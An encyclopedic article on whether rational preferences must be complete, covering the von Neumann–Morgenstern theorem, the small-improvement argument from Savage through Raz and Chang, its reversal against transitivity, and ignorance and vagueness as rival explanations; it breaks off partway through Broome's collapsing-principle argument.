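# Small-improvement arguments, value parity and the completeness axiom: can an artificial agent coherently leave options unranked?

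## What it means for preferences to be complete

In decision theory, a preference is a comparison that an agent makes between two options, such as preferring tea to coffee. Under the completeness axiom, for any two options, however different, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Economists build most of their models of choice on this axiom. People have doubted it since its best-known use in the 1940s, and economists and philosophers have since collected cases in which a reasonable person seems neither to prefer one option nor to regard the two as equally good. The axiom matters to research on artificial intelligence because of a common prediction that advanced AI systems will act as maximizers of expected utility. An agent that leaves some options unranked is not such a maximizer, so the prediction depends on whether a capable agent has to rank all its options.

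### Strict preference, indifference and gaps

The basic relation is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers X to Y when it holds X to be at least as preferred as Y. Logicians could start elsewhere, but for convenience, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), they usually take weak preference as given and define the other relations from it. Two yes-or-no questions then settle how any pair of options stands:

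| Does the agent weakly prefer X to Y? | Does it weakly prefer Y to X? | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for X |
| no | yes | strict preference for Y |
| yes | yes | indifference |
| no | no | preferential gap |

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, give a medical example of preferences that might be incomplete. A patient must choose between a treatment that should give her twenty more years of life at 70 per cent quality and one that should give her fifteen years at 90 per cent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, so a patient who accepted that arithmetic would prefer the first. But the arithmetic assumes a rate at which she would trade length of life for quality, and she may have no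 such rate.

Transitivity is a separate requirement, which says that an agent who weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z also weakly prefers X to Z. The patient can satisfy it and still have her gap. Suppose that she also considers twenty years at 90 per cent, which she ranks above her original two treatments, and fifteen years at 70, which she ranks below them. If we draw the four treatments as points, with a line down from each to those she ranks immediately below it, the original two sit in the middle, each joined to the top and the bottom but not to each other. The drawing is a diamond, and the ordering is partial. A complete ordering is like a ladder, with every option on a rung and tied options sharing one. To complete hers, the patient would have to rank one of the two middle treatments above the other or put both on the same rung.

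If she is indifferent between two options, anything she prefers to one she must also prefer to the other. So if she were indifferent between the treatments, adding a twenty-first year at 70 per cent to the first would make her prefer it to the second. If she has a preference gap instead, she may still prefer neither, even with the extra year. The small-improvement argument relies on this difference.

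An agent's preferences can also be complete without being transitive. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full professorship. He has a preference between every pair of jobs, but those preferences form a cycle.

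Some economists start from strict preference, which makes it easy to define gaps away by accident. If "indifferent" just means "has no strict preference either way", the word covers both ties and gaps, and completeness holds automatically. But indifference is then no longer transitive. The patient would be indifferent between twenty years at 70 per cent and fifteen at 90, and between fifteen at 90 and twenty-one at 70, while she plainly prefers twenty-one years to twenty. Karni and Vierø also start from strict preference but avoid this problem with a more careful definition. They say an agent weakly prefers X to Y when everything it strictly prefers to X it also strictly prefers to Y. The patient fails this test in both directions. She strictly prefers twenty-one years at 70 per cent to the first treatment but not to the second, and sixteen years at 90 per cent to the second but not to the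 first, so her preferences have a gap between the two treatments.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The axiom is important because of a theorem that goes back to the 1944 book on game theory by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The options in the theorem are lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with only one prize. The theorem has four axioms.

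1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other, so that anyone offered tea or cocoa wants one more or finds them level.
2. Transitivity: an agent that weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z weakly prefers X to Z, so that whoever ranks tea above cocoa and cocoa above coffee ranks tea above coffee.
3. Independence: an agent that strictly prefers X to Y keeps that preference when the same chance of some third thing Z dilutes both, so that a person who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.
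4. Continuity: if an agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y and prefers Y to some other mixture of them, so that a person who ranks £100 above £10 and £10 above a broken leg will give up the sure £10 for the £100 if the risk to the leg is small enough, and will keep the £10 if the risk is large.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u*, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent weakly prefers lottery X to lottery Y exactly when

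Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X and the sums run over all outcomes. Each sum is the expected utility of a lottery. The preferences fix *u* except for its zero point and its unit, much as the facts about heat leave open whether to use Celsius or Fahrenheit.

This is all that it means for an agent to be "representable as maximizing expected utility". Earlier economists had treated utility as a quantity of pleasure that explained preferences. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure this quantity accurately, and after him preference became the basic notion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility function is constructed by a theorist to reflect preferences the agent already has. So an agent may satisfy the theorem without calculating anything, storing any numbers internally or enjoying tea more than coffee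 by a measurable amount. The representation doesn't limit what the agent cares about either, since a miser and a saint can both have one. The theorem applies only to agents that meet the four axioms, and it leaves open whether any actual agent does and whether any agent ought to.

Expected utility theory needs completeness partly because it represents preferences with numbers. Of any two numbers, one is at least as great as the other, so if expected utilities match weak preference exactly, the agent must rank every pair of lotteries.

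The proof uses completeness to assign each outcome a utility. Let tea be the best outcome, coffee the worst, and cocoa something in between. Consider the lotteries that give tea with probability p and coffee otherwise. By independence, a higher p is always better. When p is close to 1 the agent prefers the lottery to cocoa, and when p is close to 0 it prefers cocoa. By continuity, neither range of p includes its inner end point, so at least one value of p lies in neither range. At that value the agent has no strict preference in either direction. Completeness then implies that the agent is indifferent, and transitivity ensures that this happens at only one value. If that value is 0.6, cocoa has a utility of 0.6 on a scale where tea has 1 and coffee 0. By independence, the theorist can replace every outcome in a lottery with the tea-and-coffee gamble that the agent finds equally good, so lotteries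 are ranked by their total chance of tea, which is their expected utility.

Without completeness, the agent might prefer cocoa whenever the chance of tea is below 40 per cent, prefer the gamble whenever it is above 70, and have no ranking in between. No single number then represents cocoa's utility. Aumann (1962) proved in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that a utility function respecting all the agent's strict preferences still exists, though it also ranks pairs that the agent does not.

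### Wanting one thing more, and one thing's being better

A preference ordering records which options a particular person, firm or machine wants more. A value ordering records which options are better, and is supposed to hold whoever is judging. For example, one treatment may be better than another whatever the patient wants. The two orderings share their formal properties, and logicians use the same symbols for both, but economists argue mostly about preferences and philosophers mostly about value.

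Preferences can have gaps where the ranking of options by value has none, and the reverse. A student may wholeheartedly prefer a career in law to one in music while granting that neither is better and that they are not equally good. Another student may have no preference between two jobs because she knows nothing about either, although one is better in every way. An argument that two goods have no ranking in value therefore does not by itself show that rational preferences contain gaps. It needs a further, disputable premise about how preferences should follow value, for instance that nobody should prefer one option to another unless it is better.

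Preferences can be incomplete for different reasons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences distinguishes by how the missing ranking could be filled in. Where the agent merely lacks knowledge or has not reflected, a complete ranking may underlie the apparent gap, and there is exactly one right way to fill it. In other cases there are several ways to fill the gap, and nothing settles which one the agent will arrive at. In still others there is no way to fill it, because the agent cannot compare the advantages of the two options in common terms. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda would be worse. Many gaps are also harmless. Someone who is choosing among five objects and prefers the first to each of the rest does not need to rank the other four.

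Any comparison of value is a comparison in some respect, which the philosopher Ruth Chang calls the "covering consideration" in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*. Cheese is better than chalk in taste, for example, but the question of which is better is incomplete unless a respect is stated or understood. Two careers may be impossible to rank as sources of purpose even though one clearly offers more financial security.

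Two items are noncomparable when the covering consideration fails to apply to one or both of them. The number four and the colour blue, for example, are noncomparable in tastiness because neither can have a taste. No one ever has to make a choice that depends on such a comparison, and the philosophical dispute leaves these cases aside. Two items are incomparable when the covering consideration applies to both but no positive value relation holds between them. To state a positive relation, such as "better than", is to say how the items stand to each other, whereas to state a negative one, such as "not better than", is to say only how they do not.

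Here, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, two items are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. If better, worse and equally good are the only positive relations, incommensurable items are also incomparable. Chang holds that there is a fourth relation, parity, which would allow two items to be incommensurable and still comparable.

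Chang herself uses the word differently again, calling two items incommensurable when no unit measures the value of both. This sense goes back to the Greek discovery that the side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure. She argues that justice and mercy plausibly have no common unit, yet one may still be better than the other with respect to, say, the security of a state. Joseph Raz, one of the main defenders of the idea that some options have no ranking, uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms, which Chang regrets. The distinction matters for arguments because it is easy to grant that friendship and money have no common unit, but this does not rule out a friendship being worth more than a sum of money.

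### Choosing without preferring

One might object that agents have to do something. The patient will leave the clinic with one treatment or the other, and on this view her choice shows that she preferred it or was at least indifferent. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. On that definition completeness is almost automatic, since no single choice between two options could be evidence against it. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, contrasts this revealed preference, which theorists do not naturally take to be incomplete, with psychological preference, which they do. Most economists have not fully followed Samuelson.

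On the psychological reading, preference can't be inferred from choice because people can choose arbitrarily. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser use the word "picking" for what a shopper does when she has enough reason to take either of two identical tins and just takes one. The tins are equally good, but an agent with a gap in her preferences can also pick. The patient may toss a coin to choose a treatment without changing her attitude to either one. An observer who watched her toss the coin a hundred times still couldn't tell whether she is indifferent or has a gap.

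Defining preference by choice does not remove the difficulty either. Suppose that the patient picks fifteen good years over twenty poorer ones on Monday, and on Tuesday picks twenty poorer years less a month over the same fifteen good ones. If every choice reveals a weak preference, transitivity implies that she weakly prefers the twenty years less a month to the full twenty. She strictly prefers the full twenty, however, so her preferences are complete but not transitive. An economist who wants to keep both axioms must add that a rational person would not choose this way, which is a substantive claim about rationality that does not follow from the definition.

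### Aumann's doubt

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for a person who can neither say which of two alternatives he prefers nor call them equally desirable. Robert Aumann, who first worked out the theory for such people, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms in a passage Lederman quotes. He wrote that, like some of the other axioms, it describes real life inaccurately, but unlike them he found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

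Aumann had several reasons for rejecting completeness as a norm. Some of the decisions it covers are highly hypothetical, and a person who will never face them may feel unable to reach an honest verdict. Others are too complex for intuition, and he may prefer to make no decision. A defender of the axiom can answer that these are limits of time and brainpower, and that an ideal reasoner would have filled in the ranking. That answer is harder to give in Aumann's last case. A man prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea. With the chances reversed, he prefers the lottery. The theorem requires an exact probability in between at which he is indifferent, and he is unwilling to name one. He knows the probabilities and how all three drinks taste, so it is not obvious what further information or calculation would help him name it. Aumann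 asked whether it is rational to force a decision in such a case.

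## The small-improvement argument

In Aumann's example, a man prefers tea to coffee but cannot name the chance of tea at which a lottery over the two drinks would match his cup of cocoa. Suppose that when the chance of tea is 50 per cent, he prefers neither the lottery nor the cocoa. Raising the chance to 51 per cent gives him a lottery he likes better than the first. If he was indifferent between the first lottery and the cocoa, he should now prefer the new lottery to the cocoa. If he still prefers neither, then at 50 per cent he had no preference and was not indifferent either, so his ranking has a gap. The small-improvement argument applies the same test to any two options between which an agent has no preference. If slightly improving one option does not make the agent prefer it to the other, the agent was not indifferent between them.

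### From Savage's bonus to Raz's clarinettist

The statistician Leonard Savage used a sweetener to detect indifference. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972, first published in 1954) considered a person who has to decide between two acts and takes one. The person may prefer that act, or may regard the two as equivalent and have chosen haphazardly. Savage suggested attaching an arbitrarily small bonus to either act, since someone who is truly indifferent will presumably choose whichever act carries the bonus. He was not quite satisfied with this test, because whoever runs it must already know what counts as a small bonus for that person. He was even less satisfied with asking the person to introspect, since he thought that decisions should settle, at least in principle, what someone prefers.

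Savage did not pursue the case in which the bonus makes no difference. A few pages later he mentioned the temptation to treat preference as a partial ordering, which would express "introspective sensations of indecision or vacillation". He conjectured that this would prove a blind alley, but added that only an enthusiastic exploration could shed real light on the question.

In 1958 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce published a version of the argument that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he attributed to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Among philosophers, the argument starts with Ronald de Sousa's 1974 paper "The Good and the True". Thomas Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* (2023) quotes a passage in which de Sousa's narrator has found a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000, and sets out to bring her to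 a clear preference. He expects this to be easy, because everyone prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so by the axioms she must prefer $1,500 to her virtue by exactly the same margin. But she does not. De Sousa wrote out her preferences as if she were indifferent between $1,000 and virtue and between virtue and $1,500, while preferring $1,500 to $1,000, but remarked that he "would prefer to say" that the alternatives are incomparable.

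The argument requires a clear improvement that still leaves the comparison with the other option unsettled. The improvement need not be small, and an extra $500 was not a small sum in 1974. Small improvements are the most likely to meet the requirement, however, since a large enough sum might have settled the matter for her.

Other philosophers applied the argument to what is good rather than to what people want. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. Neither the First Poet nor the Novelist is a worse writer than the other, but the Second Poet is a little better than the First. If the First Poet and the Novelist were equally good, the Second Poet would have to be better than the Novelist, and Parfit thought the Second Poet need not be. Parfit called the First Poet and the Novelist "roughly equal", an idea close to Chang's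 parity. In 1985, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used the argument in discussing moral dilemmas. In some dilemmas different values conflict, as when Jean-Paul Sartre's pupil had to choose between joining the Free French in England and staying at home with his mother.

The best-known version is in chapter 13 of Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Raz turned the example into a general test. As *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) states it, two valuable options are incomparable if neither is better than the other and there could be a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other.

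Raz concluded that reason does not rank the two careers, so a person can choose either law or the clarinet without acting against reason. But he did not think the choice was unimportant, as a shopper's choice between two identical tins is. In a later essay, "Incommensurability and Agency", he described reasons as making some options eligible and the will as choosing among them. The lawyer's reasons explain why law was worth choosing but not why she chose it over music, and on Raz's view this does not make her any less rational.

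### The premises and the hidden step

Chang named the argument in 2002 and gave an example in which a career in corporate law gains $1,000 in salary and is still not better than a career in philosophy. The same reasoning applies to value and to preference, with A as the legal career, A+ as the legal career with the higher salary and B as the career in philosophy.

| Step | About value | About preference |
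|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither A nor B is better than the other. | The agent prefers neither A nor B to the other. |
| 2 | A+ is better than A. | The agent prefers A+ to A. |
| 3 | A+ is not better than B. | The agent does not prefer A+ to B. |
| 4 | Anything better than one of two equally good things is better than the other. | An agent that prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z prefers X to Z. |
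| Conclusion | A and B are not equally good either, so they are incommensurable. | The agent is not indifferent between A and B either, so it has a preferential gap. |

If A and B were equally good, then A+, which is better than A, would also be better than B by step 4. This contradicts step 3, so A and B are not equally good.

People who present the argument often leave step 4 unstated, although the argument depends on it. In the preference version, this step follows from the transitivity of weak preference. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z. By transitivity, it weakly prefers X to Z. If it also weakly preferred Z to X, then, because it weakly prefers Y to Z, it would weakly prefer Y to X, which contradicts its strict preference for X over Y. So it strictly prefers X to Z.

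Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter claimed that the argument does not need transitivity. They assumed that A and B are equally good, replaced B with A in "A+ is not better than B", and obtained "A+ is not better than A", which contradicts step 2. They thought that ordinary logic permitted the replacement. Raleigh replies that logic permits it only for identical things, and a legal career and a musical career are not identical. Swapping items because they are equally good relies on a principle that Chang calls the substitutability of equality, which implies step 4. Van Hees and colleagues prove that, given steps 1 to 3, the conclusion follows if and only if step 4 holds among the three options.

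They also show that the change to A need not be an improvement. If we make the legal career slightly worse and the musical career is still not better than it, the original careers cannot have been equally good, provided that anything worse than one of two equally good things is also worse than the other. A neutral change can work too. In their example, a music lover has no preference between a 1966 performance of *Tristan und Isolde* and Bob Dylan's first Amsterdam concert of 2009. She is indifferent between that concert and his second one there, but she prefers the second concert to the opera because it included a bleak song that he had not sung at the first. If indifference is transitive, she cannot have been indifferent between the opera and the first concert.

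Steps 1 to 3 rest on judgements about cases, and a defender of completeness can reject them. Donald Regan holds that a fully rational person would never judge that A+ is better than A but not better than B, and should say only that she is uncertain how the options compare. Others say that "better" is vague and that the careers are a borderline case. Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza accepted that there may be reasons to believe each premise but argued that these reasons conflict, so nobody has good grounds for believing all the premises together. Carlson answered in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) that changing one premise removes the conflict.

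The preference version also needs the premise that a rational agent may have preferences like those of de Sousa's woman. The fact that people often have such preferences does not show that completeness is mistaken as a norm, just as people's errors in arithmetic do not refute arithmetic. The argument doesn't require that every rational agent have them. Completeness as a norm applies to all agents and all pairs of options, so one permissible exception is enough to refute it.

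### Turning the argument round

Anyone who accepts steps 1 to 3 has to give up either completeness or transitivity. The argument is usually presented as a reason to give up completeness, with no explanation of that choice. Raleigh points out that someone could just as well start from completeness. The agent prefers neither A nor B, so by completeness it is indifferent between them. It prefers A+ to A but does not prefer A+ to B, so step 4 is false and transitivity fails.

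De Sousa himself first wrote out the woman's preferences as intransitive indifference, and only then said that he would rather call the alternatives incomparable. Intransitive indifference is also the natural reading in Savage's formal system, where the basic relation between acts is "is not preferred to". That relation makes completeness automatic, as does defining indifference as the lack of a strict preference. Steps 1 to 3 then count against transitivity.

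Intransitive indifference is not an outlandish idea. In 1956, two years before he published Raiffa's argument, Luce described someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Imagine 401 cups, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before. The drinker cannot taste the difference between any cup and its neighbour and is indifferent between them, but he is not indifferent between the first and the last. Luce called an ordering with this structure a semiorder. In its simplest form, each option X has a number u(X), and the agent prefers X to Y exactly when the difference is large enough to notice:

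u(X) − u(Y) > 1.

Suppose an agent assigns each option a number, prefers the option with the higher number when the two differ by more than 1, and is otherwise indifferent. For every pair, it either prefers one option or is indifferent, so its preferences are complete. If A is 0, B is 0.6 and A+ is 1.2, the agent prefers A+ to A, but it is indifferent between A and B and between B and A+. An agent that can't perceive small differences can therefore satisfy steps 1 to 3 even though its preferences are complete.

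This model does not fit the career cases well, though. The coffee drinker is indifferent because he fails to notice a small change. The person choosing a career notices the small change, since she prefers the higher salary, and she can easily tell law from music, but she has no ranking of two such different careers.

A second sweetening helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose the agent prefers A++ to A+ and A+ to A. In a semiorder with a threshold of 1, A++ then lies more than 2 above A. If the agent does not prefer B to A, B lies at most 1 above A, so A++ is more than 1 above B and the agent must prefer it to B. If de Sousa's woman prefers $2,000 to $1,500 and $1,500 to $1,000, but will not rank any of these sums against her virtue, no single threshold can represent her preferences. One could set a wider threshold for comparisons between unlike things, but it would only record that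 she does not rank the sums against her virtue, because it would not describe any failure to notice a difference.

Even in the coffee case, a rational agent may not need to have intransitive indifference. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. He can still tell the one-lump cup from the two-lump cup indirectly, because only the one-lump cup tastes different from the three-lump cup. So he need not be indifferent between them just because they taste the same side by side.

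The reversal also requires giving up more than transitivity. The original argument needs only a much weaker assumption to show that there is a gap somewhere. Van Hees and colleagues use a condition, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, that rules out any cycle of weak preferences that includes a strict one. Suppose the agent is indifferent between A and B. If it also weakly preferred B to A+, there would be a cycle from B to A+ to A and back to B, with a strict preference for A+ over A. The condition forbids this, so the agent does not weakly prefer B to A+. By step 3 it does not strictly prefer A+ to B either, so there is a gap between A+ and B. If the agent is not indifferent between A and B, the gap is between those two instead. To keep completeness, one has to accept the cycle.

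Van Hees and colleagues do not think the argument establishes incompleteness, because a complete ranking of the three options is possible if one tolerates this cycle. An agent with that ranking could still choose well among the three. It could take either A+ or B, since each is at least as preferred as every other option. An agent with gaps in its ranking could also take either, since it prefers nothing to A+ or to B. Both agents would turn down A. Van Hees and colleagues reach the surprising conclusion that the argument may reveal a problem for rational choice only if the ranking is complete, since the cycle arises only then.

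Raleigh points out that transitivity is itself still disputed, in reply to the obvious defence that it is more secure than completeness. The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump, but some philosophers reply that an agent who sees the pump coming can refuse to trade. Money-pump arguments for transitivity also assume completeness, so they can hardly help someone decide which of the two axioms to reject. Larry Temkin has argued that a thing's value may depend on what it is compared with, in which case "better than" may not be transitive. Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl defend completeness on linguistic grounds, holding that comparatives in natural language leave no room for gaps, although John Broome thinks the linguistic evidence supports transitivity and not completeness. Raleigh also cites an experiment by Messerli and Reuter which suggests that a significant majority of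 ordinary people would violate transitivity in hard cases. It is unclear how much weight this evidence deserves, since someone who calls two careers "equally good" may mean only that neither is better.

Raleigh is right that the argument alone cannot establish which axiom should go, but the case for giving up completeness rather than transitivity differs between its two versions. "Equally good" seems to work like "equally tall". If Ann is taller than Ben, and Ben and Carl are equally tall, then Ann is taller than Carl, and someone who denied this would seem not to understand the words. So step 4 is hard to give up in the value version, unless Temkin is right about value. In the preference version, much depends on what a preference is. If it is whatever a person's choices reveal, completeness is nearly automatic and the reversed argument is the natural one. If it is an attitude that explains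 choices, a person can lack it. Calling that lack "indifference" implies that she treats the options as interchangeable, and her response to the sweetening is evidence that she does not. Raleigh leans weakly towards keeping transitivity, which he suspects is closer to what people ordinarily mean by choosing rationally.

### Unranked options and whole kinds of good

Raz's example is compatible with ranking some careers in law against some in music. A brilliant career as a clarinettist is plainly better than a dismal one as a lawyer. Chang calls this a nominal-notable comparison, because it sets a poor example of one value against a fine example of another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the clarinettist's career is not at least as good in every respect. Even a bad lawyer may protect her clients' rights, which the clarinettist does not do. So judging the clarinettist's career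 better means weighing different kinds of good against each other.

Regan takes such verdicts as evidence that a common measure exists, and that people who find two careers unrankable have failed to apply it. But a measure that ranks some pairs may not rank all of them. Similarly, Aumann's man had firm preferences when the chance of tea was high or low, but none in between. In such cases, options are unranked only within a limited range, and a large enough improvement can move an option out of it.

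Raz has a separate argument that does concern whole kinds of good. Suppose someone offers you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks this is partly because refusing to put a price on companionship has symbolic significance. He writes that a "belief in incommensurability is itself a qualification for having certain relations". In his view, someone who would weigh a spouse's company against money is not capable of companionship, though their life may be fulfilling in other ways. Raz does not say that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who gave it up for money would be acting against reason, and he denies that.

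Raz's argument does not use sweetening, and raising the offer would only add to the insult. Chang objects that it makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in, since the convention of marriage, for example, gives the refusal its meaning. A separate problem is that someone may have good reason to refuse to compare a marriage with a sum of money even if there is a fact about which is worth more. So the argument better supports the claim that a reasonable person can have gaps in her preferences than the claim that there are gaps in value itself.

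## Ignorance and vagueness as rival explanations

A person who compares Raz's two careers may find neither better, even after the lawyer's salary rises, but this does not show that the ranking has a gap. One career may be better, or the two may be equally good, and she may be unable to tell. Or the phrase "better than" may be vague, as "bald" is, and the two careers may be a borderline case. On both views every pair of careers has a ranking, and people who rely on the small-improvement argument mistake ignorance or vagueness for a gap.

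### A ranking that nobody can see

Suppose the legal career pays $70,000 a year and its improved version pays $71,000. If every pair of careers has a ranking, and each rise in salary makes the legal career better, then there is a break-even salary at which the legal and musical careers are equally good. The musical career is better below that salary, and the legal career is better above it. The small-improvement argument then fails wherever the break-even salary lies. If it is not $70,000, one of the original careers is better than the other, which contradicts step 1. If it is $70,000, the original careers are equally good and the improved legal career is better than the musical one, which contradicts step 3.

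Someone who does not know the break-even point can still find both steps attractive. If, for all she knows, it lies anywhere between $60,000 and $90,000, she can't see that either career is better, and another $1,000 hardly changes that. But failing to see that one career is better is different from seeing that neither is. Regan made this objection to Raz in 1989, and Christopher Gowans later made it to Sinnott-Armstrong. In a recent version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Forrester (2022), options can seem incommensurable only because the knowledge needed to rank them is hard or even impossible to get.

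Part of her ignorance is ordinary, such as not knowing whether she would get on with her colleagues or tire of rehearsals. If that were all she did not know, a full description of both lives would end her hesitation, but it seems that it would not. She could know every case the lawyer will win and every concert the clarinettist will give, and still not know how to weigh one against the other. So the ignorance view has to be that the relative weight of such things is also a fact she does not know.

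Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, answers the ignorance explanation with a case in which nothing seems hidden. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the jasmine would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. You know how the drinks taste, and you are the authority on which tastes better to you, so any further ranking would have to be one you could not discover even in principle. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested to her that memory might be at fault, since the taste of the coffee fades before you get to the tea. Chang replied that the example works as well with two dresses seen side by side.

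Nobody has this sort of authority over which of two careers is better. For cases like these, Chang imagines a committee comparing two philosophers, Aye and Bea, on the talent shown in their writings. The members read everything, consult experts and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks they have positive evidence for this, not just a lack of evidence that either is ahead, and that anyone who calls such judgements mistaken must explain why careful people keep making the same mistake. This argument is weaker than the one about drinks, because a thorough search can rule out a large difference in talent much more easily than a small one, and a defender of a hidden ranking needs only a small difference.

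A defender can also borrow from a theory of vague words. Epistemicists about vagueness, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that for hair of a given thickness and arrangement, an exact but unknowable number of hairs separates the bald from the rest. (Chang uses "epistemicist" more broadly, for anyone who thinks hard cases have a hidden ranking.) If "better than" has a boundary of this kind, complete information about both lives would not reveal the break-even salary, just as counting a man's hairs does not reveal whether he is bald. This explains why research doesn't help, but it requires us to believe that, say, $83,212 is the break-even salary and $83,213 is not. Epistemicists reply that people's use of a word fixes its boundary in a way too intricate for anyone to trace.

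### Borderline cases of "better than"

Chang has a version of the small-improvement argument that does not depend on judging any particular pair. Its premise is that one extra dollar of salary can't turn a career from worse than a very different career into better than it. A legal career with a very low salary is worse than a given musical career, and one with a very high salary is better, so there must be some salary in between at which it is neither. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary either. If they were, fifty cents less would make the legal career worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a one-dollar raise would turn it from worse to better, which the premise rules out.

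The premise resembles the claim that losing one hair cannot make a man bald. That claim seems true of each hair, but applying it repeatedly leads to the absurd conclusion that a man with no hair is not bald. This is the sorites paradox, which arises for any word with borderline cases. Chang's argument does not have exactly this form, but she grants that someone might still suspect that it depends on the vagueness of "better than".

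Supervaluation is the usual way to make the suspicion precise. A sharpening draws an exact boundary for a vague word while respecting all the clear cases. On this approach, a sentence is true if it holds on every sharpening, false if it holds on none, and neither true nor false otherwise.

Each sharpening of "better than" sets a break-even salary, at which the legal career is exactly as good as music. If the permissible break-even salaries run from $60,000 to $90,000, it is neither true nor false that law at $70,000 is better than music, or that it is worse. But on every sharpening it is better, worse or equally good, so it is true that the careers have a ranking, although no particular ranking is the true one. Similarly, it is true that some dollar takes the legal career from worse than music to at least as good, but this is not true of any particular dollar.

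Step 1, that neither career is better, holds only on the sharpening that puts the break-even at exactly $70,000. Step 3, that the improved legal career is not better than the musical one, holds only on sharpenings that put it at $71,000 or more. Each step is therefore neither true nor false, and no sharpening makes both true. This would explain why each step is tempting by itself. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, concluded that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Gustafsson, his co-author on the criticism that Carlson answered by changing a premise, also thinks that indeterminacy defeats the argument, but rejects Espinoza's reasoning.

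The word "not" in the premises can mean "not true" or "false". If step 1 means only that it isn't true that either career is better, our hesitation supports it well. But the conclusion is then only that it isn't true that the careers are equally good, which a believer in vagueness accepts. If step 1 means that it is false that either career is better, the argument establishes a real gap in the ranking, but hesitation supports this reading less well, since we also hesitate over borderline cases. Anyone making the argument therefore needs a reason to think the careers are not a borderline case.

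Chang gives two reasons to think that hard comparisons are not borderline cases of a vague term. First, we are as willing to call Herbert, whose hair is thinning, bald as not bald, but when we compare Aye with Bea, we incline towards "Aye is not more talented" and feel no matching pull towards "Aye is more talented". Second, the two kinds of case are settled differently. Suppose Jack must sort statements into a "true" pile and a "false" pile, and nothing else depends on the outcome. He may toss a coin to place "Herbert is bald", and if Jill puts it in the other pile, they do not really disagree. But if Jack puts "Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo" in the "true" pile and Jill puts it in the "false" pile, they have something to argue about, and tossing a coin would be inappropriate. It would be even less appropriate if the question were whether keeping a promise is morally better than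 making many people happy.

The second reason is stronger, but a believer in vagueness has an answer. We use "better" to decide what to do and whom to admire, so choosing a sharpening for it commits us in ways that choosing one for "bald" does not. Competent speakers might therefore argue about which sharpening to adopt even though the meaning of "better" leaves several open. Chang considers a similar proposal, on which each permissible way of weighing originality against clarity is a sharpening of "more talented". She objects that people also genuinely disagree about the weights, and that all existing accounts of vagueness allow us to settle borderline cases by fiat. A believer in vagueness therefore needs to describe a kind of vagueness that leaves room for argument, but her objection doesn't show that none exists.

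### Broome's argument from the collapsing principle

Raz thought that some comparisons of value are indeterminate and that others are cases of incomparability. John Broome's 1997 essay "Is Incommensurability Vagueness?" contains an argument that the two cannot occur together. It relies on a collapsing principle for comparatives, in which "Fer" stands for any comparative, such as "taller" or "better":

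Whenever "y is Fer than x" is false and "x is Fer than y" is either true or indeterminate, "x is Fer than y" is in fact true.

The idea behind the collapsing principle is that x has an advantage if it is at least a candidate for being Fer and y is not, so x should count as Fer than y. Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* illustrates Broome's reasoning with a job in philosophy and a range of jobs in banking, and the same reasoning applies to music and law.

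1. Suppose there are real gaps. The legal career is clearly worse than the musical one at $10,000 and clearly better at $1 million. For a zone of salaries in between, it is false that law is better, false that music is better and false that they are equally good.
2. Suppose the zone has a vague upper edge. At some salary, say $90,000, it is indeterminate whether the legal career is still in the zone or already better than the musical one.
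3. Then it is not false that law at $90,000 is better than music.
4. But it is false that music is better than law at $90,000, since music is not better than any legal career in the zone or above it.
5. By the collapsing principle, it is true that law at $90,000 is better than music, so this career is above the zone after all, and the supposed vague edge is not vague.

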